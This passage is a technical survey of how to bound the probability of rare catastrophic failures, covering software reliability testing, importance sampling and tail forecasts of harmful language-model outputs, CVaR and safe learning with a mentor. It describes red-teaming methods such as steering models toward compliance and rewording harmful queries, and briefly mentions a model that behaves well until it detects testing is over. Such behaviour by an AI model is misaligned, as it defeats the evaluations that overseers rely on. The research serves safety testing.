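Suppose an assessor has 90% prior confidence that a program contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe, and claims nothing else. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability sits just above the tolerated $q$. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence that $q$ is within tolerance is at least

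$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1(1-q)^n}.$$

This reaches 95% at $n \approx 0.75/q$, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. For a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, that is still 85,000 years of testing. An assessor with 95% prior confidence would need no tests. So for such extreme requirements, nearly all of the confidence has to come from prior evidence.

These formulas also assume independent trials. If test runs are nearly copies of one another, a million failure-free runs may provide little more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when prior evidence is weak and runs may be dependent, more failure-free runs can eventually lower the assessor's conservative confidence.

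Faster testing helps some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input per day in operation and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. Flight control does not benefit, because it already receives ten inputs per second in operation. They add that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. The checking must also be reliable, because if it detects only half of all catastrophes, the rule of three bound rises from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

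Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubts were now about the simulator and the program that checks the results. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor could fail at most once in $10^9$ demands, compared with once in $10^7$ for an earlier reactor.

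The arithmetic of testing is largely undisputed, but engineers disagree about what follows from it. Some reject probabilities for design faults and want better development practices instead. Others defend certifying systems without a demonstrated failure rate, on the grounds that the testing is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They also deny having proposed a universal limit on what can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Standards have not resolved the matter. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

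### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling can also reduce the amount of data needed. The tester draws examples from a distribution $Q$ under which failures are more common than under the original distribution $P$, and weights each failure $x$ by $P(x)/Q(x)$. Suppose $q$ is one in a million and $Q$ makes every failure 10,000 times more likely. A thousand samples from $Q$ then contain about ten failures, while finding as many by sampling from $P$ would take about ten million samples.

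Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often chatbots give harmful answers. They make an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that shifts it from refusing towards complying. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and reweight them to correct for the change. In tests on five models and 313 harmful queries, the method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities near $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples, a number in which direct sampling would usually find no harmful answer.

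The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per query and excluded queries whose samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of much smaller estimates. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a judge that detects harmful answers.

Importance sampling is better at measuring a known kind of failure than at ruling out unknown ones. Because probabilities sum to one, any $Q$ that makes some outputs more likely makes others less likely. If $Q$ makes the catastrophic outputs less likely, a sample from $Q$ that contains none of them gives a weaker bound than $3/n$. To improve on $3/n$, a tester has to know roughly where the failures are.

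Adversarial search, which optimizes inputs to cause a failure, has a similar limitation. Finding a failure proves that $q$ is above zero, but finding none gives no bound on $q$ unless the search is known to find most failures. The search may also find inputs too rare to matter in practice.

Wu and Hilton (2024) combined search with importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used gradients to find inputs that make a small language model more likely to output a chosen word or word fragment, then weighted those inputs by their original probability. They chose targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, measured with $2^{32}$ samples (about 4.3 billion). Each estimation method could run the model only $2^{16}$ times (65,536).

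They also tried a method that works without finding any failures. It splits the model's final activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them across samples, which turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both were more accurate than direct sampling. But importance sampling can break down when failures are hard to find. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, no feasible search will find an input that produces a given output, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

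The experiments used inputs with independently drawn tokens and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton also adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which would not be known in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

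Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of nine steps has probability 1/10 given the previous ones, the whole event has probability $10^{-9}$. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target output and generates variations of them. It was less biased than the recombination method, but it depends on a fitted distribution of activations whose tail can be wrong. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, the recombination method can still be the better choice.

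One approach uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how a simple network's layers transform the distribution of its inputs. They estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than direct sampling could detect with similar computation, with a relative error below 30%. So far, the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights and inputs that follow a known formula. Extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

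### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample and can be used to extrapolate beyond them. Using it here requires a quantity that varies even when no catastrophe occurs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probability that a query makes a model produce a harmful output. A query that produced a refusal may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and that chance is higher for some queries than for others.

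Let $p_n$ be the level that one query in $n$ exceeds. If the tail has the shape of a Gumbel distribution, one of three possible limits in the theory, then for large $n$

$$-\log p_n = K n^{-\beta}$$

for some constants $K$ and $\beta$. Jones and colleagues estimate these constants from the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set. Suppose $-\log p_n$ is 20 at $n = 100$ and 16 at $n = 1{,}000$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies it by 0.8, so it is 10.24 at $n = 100{,}000$. The corresponding probability rises from two in a billion at $n = 100$ to about 1 in 28,000. If the second measurement were 17 instead of 16, the forecast would be nearly eight times lower.

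For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

| Forecast of the highest probability | Gumbel tail | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
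| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, the average error was 0.17 powers of ten.

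The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, and they are estimates without a guaranteed failure probability. They also assume that the tail continues smoothly. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the harmful behaviour. About 99% of evaluation sets of 1,000 queries will not include it, and their ten highest probabilities will not reveal that it exists.

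### When deployment differs from testing

These numbers assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

The number of clean trials needed when testing and deployment inputs differ depends on what the tester knows about the mismatch. Let $w$ be an input's probability in deployment divided by its probability in testing, and let $q$ be the probability of catastrophe in testing. If $w$ never exceeds 10, the probability of catastrophe in deployment is at most $10q$, so the tester needs ten times as many clean trials, or 30 million in the original example. If the tester knows only that $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 2$ in testing, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds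 the deployment probability by $\sqrt{2q}$. Lowering this bound to one in a million takes $6 \times 10^{12}$ clean trials. If one deployment input in 1,000 is of a kind that never occurs in testing, no number of trials can bring the bound on the risk below 1,000.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one query, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. A user who keeps rewording a request is therefore much more likely to get a harmful answer than an average over queries suggests. Jones and colleagues also note that attackers may adapt to the model, but they did not test their forecasts under such a shift.

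Wu and Hilton propose testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every possible deployment input. This would cover a model that behaves well until it detects that testing is over. But if the wide distribution makes some inputs a billion times rarer than they are in deployment, the rule of three requires $3 \times 10^{15}$ trials without a failure for a tolerance of one in a million. Running that many trials is infeasible, so Wu and Hilton want methods that can estimate the probability of a failure without finding one.

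## Is expected loss the right target when harm is extreme or irreversible?

Tests for rare failures bound the risk only if the worst possible loss is known, and they assume that a failure during testing does no lasting harm. Even with unlimited data, expected loss may be the wrong quantity to bound, for three reasons. First, it may be infinite or depend almost entirely on events nobody has observed. Second, it treats one disaster as equal to many small losses with the same total. Third, the learner's own mistakes may leave it unable to continue.

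### An expectation set by unseen cases

The best-known example of an expectation that depends on unseen cases comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption a society should give up today for one extra unit, with certainty, about two centuries from now. Let $c$ be future consumption as a multiple of today's. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little, so Weitzman sets its value at $c^{-\eta}$, where $\eta > 0$ measures aversion to risk. With $Y = \log c$, the answer is, apart from a discount for time,

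$$\mathbb{E}[c^{-\eta}] = \mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta Y}].$$

This is an exponential moment, like the one in Hoeffding's proof. It is finite if $Y$ is normal with a known standard deviation $s$. Weitzman assumes instead that people must learn $s$ from $n$ observations, starting from a prior proportional to $s^{-k}$. Once we average over the remaining uncertainty about $s$, the density of $Y$ falls only like $|y|^{-(n+k)}$. The exponential grows faster than any power of $|y|$, so the expectation is infinite for every finite $n$.

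The expectation is infinite because of very extreme outcomes. With $n + k = 22$, $\eta = 2$ and a small sample variance, the product of density and value starts to grow only once consumption falls below about 1/60,000 of today's level, at which nobody could survive. Weitzman therefore adds a floor on consumption that depends on $\lambda$, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower probability of catastrophe. For $\eta = 2$ the floor is $1/(1+\lambda)$. By his "dismal theorem", the expectation grows without limit as $\lambda$ does, for any $n$ and $k$. For any fixed floor, the expectation converges to its true value as data accumulate, but no amount of data is enough for all floors at once. The t-test has the same weakness, since it is valid for each distribution separately but not uniformly across distributions.

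Weitzman takes $\lambda = 100$ as a rough value for one human life, in units of consumption per person, and expects a much higher value for civilization. The table shows what share of its consumption a society would give up to remove a 0.5% chance of falling to the floor, again with $\eta = 2$. Weitzman gives the middle figure, and the others follow from the same formula, $q\lambda/(1+q\lambda)$, where $q$ is the probability of the catastrophe.

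| $\lambda$ | Lowest possible consumption | Share that society would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Only the product $q\lambda$ matters, so a tenfold error in the assumed size of the harm changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in its probability.

### Can a bound on the harm rescue the expectation?

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objects to the assumption that makes the expectation infinite, which is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under this assumption, society should pay \$10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth, even if the probability of impact is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Nordhaus's alternative, in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), is to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. The published version, *The Economics of Tail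 Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), likewise describes the conditions behind the theorem as limited. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on the utility function for a cost–benefit analysis not to be fragile to the assumed distribution.

Nordhaus also looks for fat tails in economic history, using declines in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If the probability that consumption $c$ falls below $u$ shrinks like $u^a$, then $\mathbb{E}[c^{-\eta}]$ is finite when $a > \eta$. Nordhaus's estimates of $a$ range from about 2.3 for the deepest declines to 4.5, so the expectation is finite for $\eta = 2$, but only narrowly at the low end. Nordhaus gives the condition as $a > \eta - 1$, which makes the margin look wider but seems to come from using the exponent of the cumulative distribution as if it were the exponent of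 the density. The data also cover only national slumps and contain no global collapse, so applying the estimates to the cases that matter most requires extrapolation.

A physical limit on warming would still leave the damage uncertain. Nordhaus argues from ice-core data that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't raise the temperature by more than about 12°C. Weitzman, who put the chance of exceeding 10°C at roughly 5%, had already answered that a limit on temperature leaves the damage at high temperatures almost unknown. Any cap on the damage makes the expectation finite, but its value then depends on the cap. In Weitzman's view, the only legitimate solution is strong prior knowledge that limits total damage. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technicalities.

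We can sometimes choose between options even when their expected losses are infinite. Nordhaus points out that if no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they affect every policy equally and drop out of the comparison. Similarly, in least squares, the squared noise cancels when we subtract one predictor's loss from another's, even if both have infinite risk. This doesn't help when the choice of policy or predictor determines how likely the worst outcomes are.

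### Averaging only the worst cases

Suppose predictor $A$ has a loss of 1 on every example, while $B$ has a loss of 100 with probability 1% and zero otherwise. Both have a risk of 1. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $a$ of cases, separates them. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}[(L-t)_+] \right\}.$$

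The best $t$ is the quantile that separates the worst fraction $a$ of cases from the rest. For $A$ and $a = 5\%$, the minimum is 1, at $t = 1$. For $B$, $t = 0$ gives $1/0.05 = 20$ and $t = 100$ gives 100, so the CVaR is 20. This is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, since a fifth of them have a loss of 100 and the rest have none.

CVaR at level $a$ does not distinguish a rare disaster from a smaller, more frequent loss if both have the same risk and occur with probability below $a$. If a loss of $C$ occurs with probability $q < a$, and no loss otherwise, the CVaR is $Cq/a$, which is the risk divided by $a$. At the 5% level, a loss of a million that occurs once in a million examples therefore has a CVaR of 20. For non-negative losses, CVaR is also infinite whenever the risk is infinite.

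### Learning with CVaR under heavy tails

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study learners that minimize the CVaR of the sample. They assume that $M_p \le M$ for every predictor, for some $p$ between 1 and 2. For a class of pseudo-dimension $d$, their bound on the excess CVaR is of order

$$\frac{M^{1/p}}{a}\left(\frac{d\log n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

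This is the usual heavy-tailed rate divided by $a$. A lower bound shows that no learner can improve the worst-case dependence on $n$, $M$ and $a$ by more than logarithmic factors.

The logarithmic dependence on $\delta$ can't be right for the plain sample CVaR, however, because another result in the same paper contradicts it. That result uses a distribution in which slightly more than a fraction $1-a$ of the outcomes $z$ are zero and the rest have a heavy tail. One predictor has loss $z$. The other has a slightly higher loss for positive $z$, except between $n$ and $2n$, where its loss is far lower. The first predictor has a lower CVaR by a fixed margin, but the second looks better if the sample contains even one outcome in that range. This happens with probability of order $n^{1-p}$, up to logarithms, while the bound would make that probability exponentially small in $n$. The proof of the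 bound has a gap where it derives an inequality with a power of $1/\delta$ and then replaces it with a logarithmic one by citing "known results".

Mulumudi and colleagues fix this by truncating large losses at $(Mn)^{1/p}$, which gives the same rate in $n$ with a logarithmic dependence on $\delta$. In the example, ordinary ERM makes exactly the same mistake as minimizing CVaR, because most of the losses are zero and the CVaR is therefore the average loss divided by $a$. They nevertheless present the example as an instability that CVaR has and ordinary ERM lacks.

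A stricter level, meaning a smaller $a$, leaves fewer observations to learn from. Among 10,000 losses, 500 belong to the worst 5% but only 10 to the worst 0.1%. For losses with a known range, the error of the estimated CVaR is of order $1/\sqrt{an}$, so keeping the error fixed when $a$ is ten times smaller takes ten times as much data. With only a bound on the $p$-th moment, it takes 100 times as much at $p = 2$ and 1,000 times as much at $p = 1.5$, because a loss too rare to appear in the sample can raise the mean, and it raises CVaR by $1/a$ times as much.

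The same division makes CVaR sensitive to small changes in the distribution. Suppose $M = 1$, $p = 1.5$ and the loss is always zero. Changing one case in 1,000 to a loss of 100 satisfies the moment bound and raises the mean by only 0.1, but raises the CVaR at the 5% level by 2. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible effect up to a constant. They also combine truncation with median-of-means to give an estimator that tolerates a fraction $\epsilon$ of corrupted examples. Its error contains an extra term of order $\epsilon^{(p-1)/p}/a$. Like robust estimates of the mean, this estimator can discount a genuine disaster along with the corrupted records. It also searches over a grid of predictors, which is practical only in low dimensions.

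### Quantiles and thresholds need no moment

A learner who asks only how often the loss exceeds a level $t$ is back with a zero-one loss, as in the relative deviation bounds, and can use the theory for bounded losses. For a single predictor, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fraction of the sample above $t$ is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true probability for every $t$ at once. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.014. For a whole class, the error also includes the VC dimension of the events.

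Quantiles of the loss can be bounded even if the mean is infinite. The chance that 299 independent losses all lie below the 99th percentile is at most $0.99^{299}$, which is just under 5%, so the largest of them is a valid 95% upper bound on that percentile. But this bound does not limit how large losses in the worst 1% can be.

Quantiles can also be unstable when few losses lie near them. If 4.9% of losses are 100 and the rest are zero, the 95th percentile is zero. If the share rises to 5.1%, the percentile jumps to 100, while CVaR at the 5% level rises only from 98 to 100.

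Conformal risk control targets the expected loss instead. It applies to predictors with a setting that can only reduce the loss as it increases, such as the number of possible diagnoses that a program lists. The method picks the lowest setting for which

$$\frac{n\hat R + B}{n+1} \le \tau,$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ fresh examples and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on the next example is then at most $\tau$, averaged over samples. The standard form needs a known $B$ because it allows for the worst possible next loss. If $B$ is a million and $\tau$ is 1, even a sample without any losses must contain 999,999 examples.

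### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these guarantees describe a predictor's performance over many independent draws, but a learner that acts in the world may get only one attempt. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the average loss with the probability of surviving the whole learning period.

In each of $T$ rounds, an agent sees an input $x_t$ and chooses an action $y_t$. Its payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs. This product can be small even when the average payoff is close to 1. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in each round, its average payoff is 0.999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds is only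 about 1 in 22,000.

The agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. But it can ask a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle, to show what the mentor would do with the current input. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks should go to zero as $T$ grows.

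What the agent learns from one answer has to carry over to similar inputs. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for $x$, Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant $K$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \le K\,\|x - x'\|.$$

So an action that the mentor chose for a nearby input is almost as safe as the mentor's action for the current one.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof spreads the inputs evenly over $[0,1]$ and divides the interval into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $K = 1$, a wrong action has an average probability of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. An agent that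 asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Its probability of avoiding a catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The situation improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too rich. Plaut and colleagues accept a class with finite VC dimension if no round's inputs are too concentrated in a small region. Otherwise, they require finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter limit on richness that makes learning possible even when an adversary picks the inputs.

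The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight, lowers the weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor, and usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, and also whenever the current input is far from every earlier input where the mentor chose the proposed action. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one is. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each with a danger of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total of at most about 0.01.

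For inputs with $m$ coordinates, the regret is of order $T^{-1/(2m+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4m+1)/(4m+2)}$, up to logarithms and other factors. Both get worse quickly as $m$ grows. Ignoring those factors, over a million rounds the agent asks questions in 10% of rounds for $m = 1$ and in 72% for $m = 10$. For $m = 10$, halving the regret takes about two million times as many rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but the rates are far from practical for inputs with many coordinates.

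That paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change its situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting, with infinitely many possible states and no resets. The algorithm's total regret and the number of times it asks for help both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. An agent trapped early would normally lose a fixed share of its reward in every later round, so the regret bound also limits the probability of such traps.

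### Does catastrophe fit the PAC template?

One position is that expected loss can handle catastrophe if we define the loss as 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then a probability, so it can't be infinite, and a regulator can set a tolerance for disasters without averaging them with small losses. This works well for deciding whether a known kind of disaster is rare enough, but it fails for deciding how much to pay to make one less likely. That decision requires a price for the disaster, and the answer can then range from 33% to 98% of consumption. Redefining the loss also doesn't make learning safe. Bounding a one-in-a-million probability takes millions of trials, so the tester needs a simulator or another setting where failures do no lasting harm.

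A second position is that guarantees can cover catastrophic losses only if we know something about the tail from outside the data. Bahadur and Savage proved this for expected loss by showing that data alone can't bound the mean from above. Weitzman reaches a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. A known maximum or moment gives a finite bound on the risk, and dividing that bound by $a$ gives one on the CVaR, so the same knowledge also helps a user who cares more about disasters than about small losses. But if the lowest limit anyone can justify is very high, the bound will be too. Knowing the tail also doesn't let a learner try again after irreversible harm.

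Plaut and colleagues take the view that irreversible harm needs a different kind of guarantee. They write that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Their guarantee covers the whole learning period and, under the Littlestone condition, does not require independent inputs. Because its payoffs are probabilities, it avoids infinite expectations but also treats all catastrophes as equally bad.

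When mistakes are irreversible, there is a strong argument for a guarantee other than low expected loss, because a small average error is compatible with almost certain ruin. A guarantee that the agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor still depends on outside knowledge, because someone has to know that the mentor is safe enough. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion rounds without a catastrophe to show that the mentor causes at most one per billion rounds.
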